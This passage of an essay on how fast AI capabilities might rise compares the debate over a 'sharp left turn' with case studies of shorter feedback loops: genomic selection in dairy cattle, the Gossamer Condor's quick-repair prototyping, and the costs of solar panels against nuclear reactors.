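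Byrnes replaces evolution in the analogy with a designer called Ev, who designs humans, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds people playing video games and taking drugs that change the appetites she gave them, which she could hardly have predicted from her tests. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) concludes from this story that the danger depends on how closely someone supervises a learning process, and not necessarily on generations. Ev went 100,000 years between checks. Byrnes accepts that AI developers can check much more often and that this difference is important. He expects the change to self-directed learning to be "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he also expects people to waste that time.

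### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's objection to the evolution analogy is that evolution mostly did not select for skill at developing technology, an argument that does not depend on lost learning. He argues that for most of the time since the first apes, this skill made little difference to how many offspring an animal had. Once it began to matter, it improved quickly because there had been so little selection for it before. Selection does not favor a trait for benefits that only reach distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when their group gains a lot. AI developers select for useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

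Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, called this plausible but far from fully convincing. It requires that some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and that AI developers will keep pursuing all the simple, powerful changes they can. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 15%, and a commenter asked why Ngo had not moved further towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was unsure whether these were the right questions.

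Ngo's doubt about chimpanzees comes partly from simulations of how skills pass from one learner to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten copies before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts about 20 copies, and at 99% about 100. Culture might therefore have been nearly useless to apes that copied poorly and become valuable quite suddenly as they improved. In that case, earlier selection for culture would not have made the rise much smoother. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow gradually.

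Ngo notes that AI researchers can overlook a good idea for years. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. If computing power grows while an idea goes unused, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers may also train models on tasks that are easy to score and hope that broader abilities follow, which is closer to how human intelligence evolved.

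The AI researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano by describing a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. The student's progress in algebra looks sudden only because the student had been working on physics. The analogy is a good reason to expect smooth progress in abilities that developers measure and try to improve. The speed argument remains stronger for abilities that nobody tests, since a model may acquire them as a by-product of training for something else.

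### Reasoning models and long-running agents

Pope wrote his reply before companies released reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. During training, these models attempt problems with known answers, and successful attempts are reinforced. A commenter on Pope's post later asked whether very long chains on hard problems come close to meeting his three conditions. If one training step used 1,000 attempts of 100,000 words each, the model would write 100 million words for each change to its internal numbers. That is about a twelfth of the number of updates Pope attributes to a human brain in one generation.

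The ratio is large, but the comparison fails in other ways. As a reply to the comment explains, developers can train a model on the contents of its chains, whereas animals cannot pass their experiences to their offspring through their genes. The model also keeps its earlier training when it starts a new chain. Writing a word is not an update in Pope's sense, because the model's weights stay fixed while it writes.

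Agents that work on a task for hours or days are closer to the animals in Pope's account. An agent may work out how an unfamiliar program behaves, then lose this knowledge when the session ends. Kulveit made a similar point in 2023, writing that a user could explain something new to GPT-4 but the explanation would not carry over to the next conversation. In standard practice, engineers still collect data and train a model in stages, and the model does not learn from its experience after release.

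Memory systems recover some of this knowledge. An agent can save notes to a file that it or other agents read later, much as writing preserves knowledge between human generations. In January 2025, Byrnes doubted that the public models of the time could build up knowledge as people do. They could correct a mistake within the limited text they could process at once, but a lasting correction required more training. A scientific community, by contrast, removes refuted ideas from its textbooks and teaches the next generation from the revised versions. Byrnes warned that his description of AI might soon be out of date.

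Continual learning would go further than notes by changing a model's internal numbers as it works. In the comments on Pope's post, Byrnes argued that this can achieve things adding text to a model's input cannot. He compared it to learning chemistry, which no one could understand deeply from ten minutes of instruction, however good the material. A commenter replied that it is usually fairly easy for developers to train a model afterwards on what it worked out during use.

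The size of any jump would depend on how much useful learning developers now discard. Many sessions repeat one another, and a lesson learned by a thousand agents needs to be saved only once. Where agreements with customers allow it, developers can also keep records of sessions and train the next model on them, so an agent's learning may only be delayed until the next training run rather than lost for good, as an animal's was. Long-running agents therefore narrow the gap that Pope relied on, though probably by nowhere near a factor of a billion. A hundredfold gain is harder to rule out, and outsiders would struggle to estimate the gain because most session records are private.

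## Dairy cattle: what happened when the generation was shortened

Dairy breeders have come close to testing whether shorter generations speed up evolution, a test nobody can run on people. In 2008, breeders in the United States began using DNA to choose bulls as calves, instead of waiting years to see how much milk their daughters gave. Bulls then fathered the next breeding bulls at less than half the previous age, while the breeds, the companies and most of the records stayed the same.

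### Judging a bull by his daughters

A bull gives no milk, so breeders cannot measure him for the trait they most want him to pass on. According to Weigel's *A 100-Year Review*, virtually all traits of interest in dairy cattle appear in only one sex. Breeders can forecast a bull's genetic merit from his parents' records, but *Genomic selection in dairy cattle* (Schefers and Weigel, 2012) puts the reliability of that forecast at only 30 to 40%, where 100% would mean that it captured every genetic difference between bulls. Two full brothers get the same forecast, although each inherited a different half of each parent's genes.

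Breeders therefore relied on progeny testing, which judges a bull by his daughters. *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2017) describes how a bull entered the test at about one year old and technicians later recorded his daughters' milk on monthly farm visits. Pregnancy takes nine months and a heifer first gives milk at about two years, so the bull was at least five before a company could sell his semen based on the results. The best bulls were older still when they fathered the next breeding bulls. In records of Holsteins, the main dairy breed, born up to 1981, Van Tassell and Van Vleck (1991) found that these fathers were on average ten years old when their sons were born.

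### Judging a calf by its DNA

Genomic selection replaces this slow outcome with a quick prediction from a calf's DNA. A chip reads the DNA at tens of thousands of places, or markers, where cattle commonly differ by one letter. To estimate the effects of these differences, US geneticists used more than 5,000 Holstein bulls that already had progeny-test results. At each marker an animal has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, and a statistical model estimates how much each copy changes a trait such as milk yield. Suppose each copy adds 20 kg of milk at one marker, subtracts 10 kg at a second and adds 5 kg at a third. A calf with two copies at the first, one at the second and none at the third gets a forecast of +30 kg. Real forecasts add up tens of thousands of such effects, most of them tiny.

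The US Department of Agriculture released the first unofficial forecasts in April 2008 and official ones in January 2009. The laboratory work takes three days, and breeders usually test calves before they are a month old.

The markers show which stretch of chromosome the calf inherited. They need not affect milk themselves, because the effect comes from a gene somewhere in that stretch. According to Weller (2022), geneticists have identified the variant responsible for an economic trait in dairy cattle in only two cases. Breeders therefore select cattle using predictions they can check but mostly cannot explain, much as AI developers use small experiments to predict large training runs.

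Wiggans and colleagues compared August 2011 forecasts for young Holstein bulls with how the bulls' daughters had performed by December 2014. Genomic forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from the parents' records, but clearly less accurate than waiting for the daughters' records. They explained 57% of the variation in milk yield, compared with 28% for the parents' records, and 30% of the variation in daughters' fertility, compared with 17%. They also overestimated milk yield by an average of 73 kg.

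### The breeder's equation

Whether a quicker but less accurate judgement pays off depends on a formula known as the breeder's equation:

gain per year = (i × r × σ) / L

Lactanet's *How to Maximize Genetic Progress in Your Herd*, from Canada's dairy evaluation body, lists the same four factors.

- **Selection intensity (i)** is how far the chosen parents' scores lie above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. Choosing the best 10% gives about 1.75, and choosing the best 1% gives about 2.67.
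- **Accuracy (r)** is the correlation between the animals' scores and their true genetic merit. It is the square root of reliability.
- **Genetic spread (σ)** is the standard deviation of true genetic merit among the candidates. If all candidates were genetically identical, selection would achieve nothing.
- **Generation interval (L)** is the average age of the parents at their offspring's birth.

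The top of the fraction is the gain per cycle, and the bottom is the cycle time.

Canadian figures for Holsteins show how much accuracy breeders give up when they shorten the generation. CDN's *Average Gain in LPI and Pro$ Reliability Due to Genomics* (2016) gives a reliability of 83% for bulls with a first group of milking daughters, without DNA information, and at least 69% for young bulls with a genomic forecast. Accuracy is the square root of reliability, so the accuracies are 0.91 and 0.83. Suppose breeders select with an intensity of 2 in both cases. Progeny testing with a seven-year interval gains 2 × 0.91 / 7, or 0.26 standard deviations of genetic merit a year. Genomic selection with a 2.5-year interval gains 2 × 0.83 / 2.5, or 0.66. With genomic selection, each generation gains 9% less, but yearly gain is about two and a half times as large.

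That calculation covers only one of four kinds of parent. Geneticists keep separate figures for fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows, because breeders select a few bulls very strictly but need most of their cows to produce replacements. The selection differential for each kind is how far the chosen parents' estimated merit exceeds the average for their birth year. Yearly gain for the breed is the sum of the four selection differentials divided by the sum of the four generation intervals. In the late 2000s the four Holstein intervals added up to 21 years. Cutting the interval for fathers of bulls to two and a half years, with no other change, would have reduced the total to about 17 and raised yearly gain by only a quarter.

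### How much faster the cattle improved

*Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) is the main study of the change. It covers US Holsteins from 1975 to 2015 and six traits: milk, fat and protein yield, length of productive life, fertility, and a cell count in the milk that rises with udder infection. It gives the generation interval and the selection differential for each of the four kinds of parent. The interval fell from about seven years to under two and a half for fathers of bulls, and from four years to two and a half for mothers of bulls. Yearly gain rose by 50 to 100% for the three yield traits, and three- to fourfold for fertility, productive life and udder health, where it had been close to zero.

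García-Ruiz and colleagues compared the years before and after the change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) provides a partial check because it covers three breeds that adopted genomic selection to different degrees. It uses net merit, an index that converts milk, health, fertility and other traits into a cow's lifetime profit in dollars. The table compares animals born in 2011–2016 with those born in 2006–2010, using the sums of the paper's figures for the four kinds of parent.

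| Breed | Effect of shorter generations | Effect of stronger selection | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | ×1.41 | ×1.53 | ×2.15 |
| Jersey | ×1.35 | ×1.34 | ×1.81 |
| Brown Swiss | ×1.17 | ×1.04 | ×1.22 |

The sum of the Holstein generation intervals fell from 21.0 to 14.9 years, while the sum of the selection differentials rose from $845 to $1,290. Shorter generations therefore account for slightly less than half of the increase in yearly genetic gain. Brown Swiss breeders, who had tested far fewer animals, shortened their generations less and made less genetic progress. This is consistent with genomic selection causing the difference, although a small breed also supplies less data for accurate predictions.

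Selection became stronger partly because a DNA test costs far less than a progeny test. *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program* explains that breeders could therefore consider many more young bulls. Accuracy also improved for females, though it fell for bulls. A genomic forecast usually reveals more about a cow's genes than her own milk records do, and breeders have it soon after her birth. The selection differential for mothers of Holstein bulls rose by 82%, the largest increase of the four.

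Some of this increase might have happened anyway. Between 2001–2005 and 2006–2010, the Holstein selection differentials had already grown by 47%, while the generation intervals hardly changed. Similarly, Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the average net merit of bulls on the market grew by $13 a year in 2000–2004, $40 a year in 2005–2009 and $85 a year from 2011. The first increase in that rate was proportionally larger than the second, and it came before genomic selection could have had much effect.

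French results show that gain per generation can also fall. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that the generation interval for Holstein bulls halved but yearly gain rose by only 33%, so each generation gained a third less than before. In two other French breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, gain per generation fell by only about a tenth.

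Breeders cannot shorten the cycle much further. The parents of bulls are now close to the youngest age at which cattle can breed, and most Holstein bulls have mothers that had never calved before. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in Hoard's Dairyman, reports that the time from a bull's birth to the birth of his daughter's son fell from 10.5 years to four, with a minimum of two years and eight months. The geneticist John Cole notes that very young bulls also produce less semen, of lower quality, so companies have to collect from more of them. Better cows do not reach puberty sooner or have shorter pregnancies, so the faster cycle raised yearly gain once and did not compound.

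### The daughters' results still matter, but they come late

A bull that fathers calves at one year old is nearly four when his first daughters start producing milk, and nearly five when their first full season ends. If each generation takes two and a half years, his sons' sons are born when he is five. By the time breeders learn how good his first daughters are, they have chosen his sons and may be about to choose his grandsons. Under progeny testing, a bull whose merit had been overestimated from his parents' records would have failed the test before he fathered many calves, but now the error can pass through two generations before breeders detect it.

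Breeders limit this risk by relying on more bulls, so that each does less damage if he turns out worse than expected. *Increased use of young bulls in dairy cattle breeding programs* (Norman, Hutchison and Cole, 2012) found that the number of bulls that fathered young Holstein bulls rose from 126 in 2008 to 276 in 2011.

The forecasts also depend on new milk records. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, which gradually separates a marker from the gene it stood for, and this happens sooner when generations are shorter. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that geneticists must keep estimating the marker effects from fresh data. Yet once farmers can buy a forecast for a newborn calf, they have less reason to pay for milk recording. Wiggans and colleagues warned that a decline in recording could make future forecasts less accurate. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, the industry body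 that took over the US evaluations from the government, now pays for records and charges data contributors less for forecasts.

Using daughters to check and update the forecasts may also bias the results, because the usual method doesn't account for breeders having already selected the parents by DNA. It first estimates each bull's merit from his daughters without any DNA information, then uses those estimates to calculate the marker effects. Geneticists have a method that handles both kinds of data together, but in 2022 they were still adapting it to the very large US dataset.

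### Inbreeding per generation and per year

Every selected breed becomes more inbred, because the best animals tend to be relatives. An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the chance that its two copies of a gene both come from a single copy in a shared ancestor. Geneticists estimate it from pedigrees, or from DNA by looking for long stretches where both chromosomes match. Inbreeding makes an animal more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant that has no effect in a single copy. *Inbreeding depression due to recent and ancient inbreeding* reports that among 38,792 Dutch Holstein cows, each extra percentage point of inbreeding was associated with 36 kg less milk in a 305-day season and about half a day more between calvings.

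Breeders usually limit the increase in inbreeding per generation, and *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* cites a recommendation to keep it below 0.5 to 1%. A limit per generation makes biological sense because natural selection has one opportunity per generation to remove harmful variants. Farmers, however, bear the losses year by year. If inbreeding removes 1% of the remaining genetic diversity in each generation, ten generations remove about 9.6%, however long they last.

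| Generation interval | Diversity lost per year | Time to lose 9.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.14% | 70 years |
| 4 years | 0.25% | 40 years |
| 2.5 years | 0.40% | 25 years |

A breeder who stays within the limit can therefore do the same damage in 25 years that once took 70. Kent Weigel, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, told Dairy Herd Management's *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels* that inbreeding per year could not change very quickly in the past, even when breeders made many close matings, because the fathers were old.

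Inbreeding in Italian Holsteins has risen faster than shorter generations alone would explain. Ablondi and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*, compared animals born in 2006–2010 with those born in 2015–2019. The yearly increase in inbreeding rose from 0.14% to 0.47% by pedigree, and from 0.32% to 0.70% by DNA. Halving the generation interval would only have doubled these rates. At the average Italian interval of five years, the DNA-based rates equal 1.6% per generation in the earlier group and 3.5% in the later one, both above the recommended limit. DNA-based rates tend to be higher because they include the parts of the genome that breeders are deliberately making uniform. In North America, *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average DNA-based inbreeding among tested Holsteins rose from 12% for animals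 born in 2011 to 15% for those born in 2016.

If the Dutch estimate also applies in Italy, an increase of 0.70 percentage points a year lowers milk yield by about 25 kg per cow each year. US milk yields rose by an average of 125 kg a year between 1964 and 2004, so a loss of this size would slow progress without reversing it. Losing a variant from the breed is harder to correct. Gene banks store frozen semen from earlier bulls, much as Lenski's freezer stores earlier bacteria, but they can't restore a variant that nobody saved.

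### Hidden defects and falling fertility

A popular bull can also spread a harmful variant before anyone knows he has it. Suppose a bull with one copy of a lethal variant fathers 10% of all calves. Half of his calves inherit it, so 5% of the new generation are carriers. If that generation mates at random, about one calf in 1,600 in the next generation inherits two copies and dies. Progeny testing would not expose the bull, because his daughters have only one copy and are healthy. With shorter generations, both the deaths and any further spread begin sooner.

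Many of these deaths happen before birth, and the farmer notices only that a cow did not stay pregnant. Genomic data from the chips that had shortened the generation made such defects much easier to find, which also shortened the observer lag. If 5% of animals carry a variant, geneticists who test 100,000 live calves should find about 62 with two copies of the surrounding stretch of DNA. If they find none, the stretch probably contains something lethal, and they can check whether matings between carriers fail more often. Among 1,000 calves they would expect fewer than one, so finding none would not be evidence of a defect. By April 2016 the US database held DNA results for 1.1 million Holsteins.

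By 2022 the council was reporting carriers of 27 harmful recessive conditions, which lets farmers avoid mating carriers with each other. One of these conditions, a cholesterol disorder in Holsteins, kills nearly all affected calves young, according to CDCB's *Genomic evaluation of Guernseys*. Known recessive conditions still cost at least $10.7 million a year, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *Impact of inbreeding*.

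Selection had also done serious harm when the loop was slower. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes how selection from 1964 to 2004 helped raise yearly milk yield by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while the time cows took to conceive grew by about 30 days. The University of Minnesota kept a herd of unselected Holsteins under the same conditions as a selected one. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected herd, so most of the change in the selected herd came from breeding. Fertility fell almost linearly for 40 years, which gave breeders plenty of time to notice, but selecting mainly for milk kept lowering it.

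Breeders later gave fertility and health more weight in net merit, and genomic selection made selecting for those traits more effective. Genes explain only a small part of the differences in fertility between cows, so a single cow's record is a poor guide to what she will pass on. A genomic forecast combines evidence from the daughters of thousands of bulls. This is why García-Ruiz and colleagues found the largest relative gains in fertility, productive life and udder health, traits that had earlier declined in the breed. The faster loop helped these traits recover once breeders had changed what they were selecting for. If breeders had continued to select mainly for milk, it could have made fertility fall faster.

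## The Gossamer Condor: prototypes that could be repaired in a day

Engineers have more control over their cycle time than dairy breeders, who cannot shorten a cow's pregnancy. This is partly because engineers can build prototypes that are easy to repair. A well-known example is the Gossamer Condor, a pedal-powered aeroplane that the American engineer Paul MacCready built in California with friends and relatives. In August 1977 it won a prize that had gone unclaimed for 18 years.

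### Eighteen years without a winner

Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, first offered the prize in 1959, at £5,000. He later raised it to £50,000 and opened it to teams from any country. The pilot had to take off unaided and fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile (800 metres) apart, crossing the start and finish lines at a height of at least three metres. The course required a turn in each direction.

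British teams were soon flying. Students at Southampton University first flew their aircraft, SUMPAC, in November 1961 after about a year's work, and its longest flight covered about 600 metres. De Havilland engineers flew Puffin a week later, and it covered 908 metres in May 1962. Puffin crashed in April 1963, and its successor, Puffin II, did not fly until August 1965. In 1972 another aircraft, Jupiter, flew about 1,070 metres, only 18% further than Puffin had flown ten years earlier.

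In a 2003 interview, MacCready recalled that his rivals' aircraft tended to crash when the pilot tried to turn, and that repairs took six months. *Gossamer Condor*, published by AeroVironment, the company he founded, claims that other teams needed a year's work for each test flight. That cannot be true of all of them, since Puffin made its first flight and its best one within six months of each other. But the crash of 1963 did set Puffin's builders back over two years, some of which they spent on a new wing.

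### Large, light and slow

MacCready owed $100,000, and the prize was worth about the same. In early 1976 he sketched conventional designs, but gave up because they resembled the British ones. That summer, while timing the circles of soaring hawks on a family holiday, he began thinking about size. A hang glider with a nine-metre wingspan needs about 1.25 horsepower to stay up. If it were three times as large in every dimension but no heavier, it would have nine times the wing area. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the glider could fly at a third of the speed. It would descend at the same angle, so it would lose height a third as fast and need only about 0.4 horsepower. A good cyclist can produce that for several minutes.

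*Aerodynamics of Flight at Speeds Under 5m/s* (Lissaman, Jex and MacCready, 1979) gives the power required by an aeroplane of a fixed shape as proportional to total weight^(3/2) divided by wingspan. The Condor weighed 32 kg when it won the prize, and its pilot weighed 62 kg. If the aeroplane had weighed twice as much with the same wingspan, the pilot would have needed about 55% more power.

The team kept the aircraft light by building it from aluminium tubes braced with piano wire and covered with thin plastic film. Its wingspan was 29 metres, similar to a DC-9 airliner's, and the final version flew at about 16 km/h. The builder Jack Lambie had doubted that such a large aeroplane could weigh so little. In *Gossamer Condor* (1978), Lambie recalls MacCready's answer that it did not need much strength, because three metres was not far to fall. Flying slowly also made crashes milder. An aircraft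 at 32 km/h, the lower end of MacCready's estimate for the British aircraft, has four times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at 16 km/h.

James Burke, a member of the team, described the repairs in a 1980 case study, reprinted in SoarTech (1987). When a tube buckled, the team cut out the damaged section and riveted in a sleeve. They taped tears in the film, and anyone with a new idea could build it from the scraps of the last crash. Larger repairs took longer than a day. When turbulence from a passing crop duster snapped the main spar, Lambie thought the repair would take a few hours. Monroe's *Pedaling Through The Sky* describes what appears to be the same accident and says the repair took a few days.

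### From 40 seconds to seven and a half minutes

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1976 | Pasadena | The crew walks a full-size frame into the air, with nobody on board |
| 26 December 1976 | Mojave | 40-second flight |
| January 1977 | Mojave | 2½-minute flight |
| March 1977 | Shafter | A redesigned aircraft flies, and soon stays up for five minutes |
| 23 August 1977 | Shafter | Prize flight of 7 minutes 27.5 seconds |

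The records differ on some details. SoarTech dates the first flight at Shafter to 4 March, while Lissaman and colleagues give 15 March. MacCready remembered about 150 flights at Mojave, but a drawing in SoarTech gives 332 for the version flown there. Over 13 winter weekends, these totals would average about 12 or 26 flights per weekend.

A better aeroplane accounts for only part of the increase from 40 seconds to two and a half minutes. MacCready's son Parker made the shorter flight, and Greg Miller, a champion cyclist, made the longer one. Lissaman and colleagues add that Miller flew in very quiet air and used the turning controls only once.

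With repairs this quick, waiting for calm weather often became the slowest step. Air draining from the mountains near Mojave left about half an hour of calm on most mornings. In March the team moved to Shafter, in the flat middle of California's Central Valley, where calm spells lasted longer. They also gained a larger hangar and local helpers, including Bryan Allen, the cyclist and hang-glider pilot who made the prize flight.

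### Why it would not turn

The first Condor flew straight but could not turn. The team tried rudders and several kinds of flaps on the wings. Tilting the small front wing worked better. It pulled the nose round, but the aeroplane still slid sideways towards the ground.

Part of the problem was that a rolling wing also moves the air around it, which resists as if the wing were heavier. This hardly affects an ordinary aeroplane, but Lambie reports that the Condor weighed about 100 kg with its pilot and had to move roughly 270 kg of air. Lissaman and colleagues divided the mass of various flying things by the mass of a cube of air large enough to enclose each one. The ratio was 0.86 for a Boeing 707 and 0.0031 for the Condor, close to a dragonfly's 0.0033, so experience with ordinary aircraft was a poor guide.

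The team found clues by towing the aeroplane behind a car and measuring the drag with a spring scale. They also pushed a small balsa model through MacCready's swimming pool, where the dense water exaggerated the effect. MacCready recalled that the pool test confirmed the problem within five minutes. They solved it by making the wingtips narrower from front to back. The resistance from the air's mass varies with the square of that width, so halving the width reduces the resistance at the tip to a quarter.

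The redesigned aeroplane could change direction slightly but still slid out of longer turns. In a turn, the outer wingtip travels further than the inner one. The first turn of the prize flight was about 130 metres across, so the outer tip followed a circle of about 80 metres radius and the inner tip one of 50 metres. The outer tip moved about 1.6 times as fast and, at the same angle to the air, would have produced 2.5 times as much lift per square metre. The inner wing therefore had to meet the air at a steeper angle. This twist also increased the inner wing's drag, which helped swing the aeroplane into the turn. Pilots of ordinary aeroplanes start a turn with the opposite control movement.

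Several people had earlier suggested twisting the wings, and Human Powered Flight's *The Gossamers* points out that the Wright brothers had done it. According to SoarTech, MacCready had assumed, without calculating, that such gentle turns would not need it. In another interview, MacCready called this one of the project's blind alleys. He adopted the idea while the team was rebuilding the aeroplane after a crash, when he worked out how much the wing had to twist. A lever under the seat now twisted the wingtips by about two degrees, and pilots immediately made smooth turns.

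### Quick repairs or a better concept?

The case study in SoarTech credits both quick repairs and slow flight for the Condor's success. Their effects are hard to separate because the light structure made both possible, but the schedule gives a rough idea of how much the repairs mattered. The project took a year from MacCready's idea to the prize, and SoarTech mentions "hundreds of flights and many crashes". If each serious crash had taken six months to repair, two would have used up the whole year.

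Testing this fast therefore depended on crashes being quick to repair, which they rarely are in projects whose prototypes take years to build. Quick repairs also made it easier to attempt turns, the manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash, because Allen usually risked only a few days' work, while a British pilot risked half a year's.

But more flights alone did not solve the turning problem. The team confirmed the first cause with a model and calculations, and MacCready could have calculated the required wing twist before the aeroplane flew. He learned from the flights which assumption was wrong. The team could not always tell from a flight what had gone wrong. They once built a second wing with a thicker cross-section, which looked smoother but flew worse. Within two weeks they had removed it and rebuilt the old one, and they won the prize without finding out why the new wing had failed.

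The British teams could not have tested as quickly with their own designs. Lambie writes that Puffin II relied on a wing with high lift for its area, which required a very smooth surface, many closely spaced ribs and a stiff covering. These features added weight. Quicker repairs would have given its pilots more practice at turning, but would not have given them more power for the turns.

The British designers of 1961 could have chosen a different design. MacCready said that "anybody in England could have had" his idea. Earlier analyses held that a human-powered aircraft had to glide at least 30 metres forward for every metre it sank, but the Condor managed only about ten. As Lambie notes, Lissaman had pointed out in 1962 that this ratio does not matter if the aircraft sinks slowly enough. But hang gliders, which gave MacCready his starting figures and his structure, became popular only in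 the 1970s, so the British designers had less to borrow from.

The concept seems to have been the more important cause, because the quick repairs depended on it. It led to a flight of two and a half minutes within five months, but the aeroplane needed seven more months of testing and redesign to complete the course.

### What outsiders could have predicted

By the end of 1976, the prize had gone unclaimed for 17 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure, or about 5% here. A better clue came in January 1977, when the Japanese aircraft Stork set a distance record by flying about 2.1 kilometres in a straight line, almost as far as the Condor's prize flight. But SoarTech reports that no human-powered aircraft had yet turned even 90 degrees.

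The team was far too optimistic about when it would win. Lambie recalls that after the flight of two and a half minutes, they went home sure they would win soon. MacCready marked out the course and called in the officials. The course would have taken at least nine minutes at the aeroplane's speed. Flight times had nearly quadrupled in a month, and at that rate would have reached nine minutes by late February. The team won six months later than that, because flight time was only a proxy for progress and did not measure the ability to turn.

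An outsider who saw the flight log in January would have had good reason to raise the estimate well above 5%, but not to predict a date. However, the team hid its work from outsiders. Lambie worried that someone would copy the design, so he told curious visitors that the first frame was a holder for water bags or a sculpture for a museum.

The prize also hid gradual progress, because a flight that covered 90% of the course won nothing. Either side of the debate about AI takeoff could therefore cite the Condor. Its flight times rose in steps over eight months, but its design differed sharply from those of earlier aircraft, and the public result changed in a single morning.

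### Across the Channel

Kremer next offered £100,000 for a human-powered flight across the English Channel. Outsiders could now study the Condor's design, but most still expected slow progress. MacCready remembered Kremer expecting to wait another 18 years. Model Aviation's *Gossamer Albatross* reports that Kremer expected a winner within five years, and is probably more reliable because it was written before the crossing. Allen made the crossing in the Gossamer Albatross on 12 June 1979, less than 22 months after the Condor's prize flight. Aeromodeller's *Gossamer Albatross* (1979) commented that nobody connected with human-powered flight could have expected such rapid progress.

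The Albatross's flight lasted 2 hours 49 minutes, about 23 times as long as the Condor's, but the power needed fell by only about 29%, from 0.35 horsepower for the Condor (Lambie) to about 0.25 for the Albatross (Monroe). A small reduction in power can greatly extend a flight because a cyclist who works slightly less hard can often continue for much longer. According to calculations in a 2016 lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, the Condor could have flown on much less power with a cleaner design.

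The team's last big improvement came suddenly, with a change of propeller. In late April 1979, Allen flew for 18 minutes with one propeller and for 69 minutes with another, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He ended the longer flight only so that another pilot could have a turn. The Channel crossing followed less than two months later.

By then, repairs were slower. In August 1978 a fault in the wing-twisting control had caused a crash that destroyed the fuselage. Monroe says the repairs went slowly, partly because the team was also changing the design and building a trailer. The Albatross used carbon fibre and flew faster than the Condor, but it needed fewer new ideas because the team had already solved the turning problem.

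MacCready was not confident the first attempt would succeed, so he used the older of his two Albatrosses and kept the better one in reserve. The team had prepared for a two-hour flight, but a headwind added almost another hour. Allen ran out of water, had cramp in both legs and felt he could not have flown another 90 metres. With a slightly stronger headwind, the same aeroplane and pilot would probably have ended up in the sea, and outsiders would have recorded another failure.

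## Solar panels and nuclear reactors: small units against large ones

MacCready's team learned quickly because it could repair one aeroplane and fly it again. Manufacturers can also learn by making many copies of a product and improving the design or the factory as they go. The number of copies might matter a lot, as solar panels and nuclear reactors illustrate. Companies have made billions of panels, while France needed only 58 reactors to generate close to 80% of its electricity. Solar power became far cheaper as production grew, but French reactors became more expensive.

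### Billions of panels and 58 reactors

World solar capacity reached 2,393 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, according to *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). If the average panel has a capacity of 500 watts, that is nearly five billion panels. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* reports that more than 500 GW was added that year, which would be about a billion panels, or over 30 a second. A modern reactor has the same capacity as about three million of these panels.

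Once a developer has permits and a grid connection, a solar farm with batteries takes one to two years to build, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Reactors take much longer. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) gives the average build time for each series of French reactors, from the start of construction to the first connection to the grid. Its cost estimates are per kilowatt of capacity, in 1998 francs to remove the effect of inflation.

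| Series | Reactors | Capacity of each (megawatts) | Construction period | Average build time | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

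France's next reactor, at Flamanville, did worse. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that the builders expected it to take 4.5 years and cost €3.2 billion. It took 17 years and cost over €23 billion, or about €14,000 per kilowatt.

A solar farm cost an average of $667 per kilowatt in 2025, down 88% from about $5,500 in 2010, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. These prices understate the cost of solar power relative to nuclear power, because panels produce nothing at night and a kilowatt of panels yields perhaps a fifth as much electricity as a kilowatt of nuclear capacity. With enough batteries to supply power around the clock, electricity from new solar farms in sunny regions costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, pv magazine reports, compared with $44 for solar power alone.

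The fall in solar costs has recently slowed. The average cost of solar electricity hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and it rose by 6% for panels that do not turn to follow the sun, according to PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026). Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025* reports that competition among manufacturers, especially in China, had pushed prices close to the cost of production. Part of the earlier fall therefore probably came from lower profits rather than better panels. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, expect further but smaller declines up to 2035.

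### Ordering reactors before the first one ran

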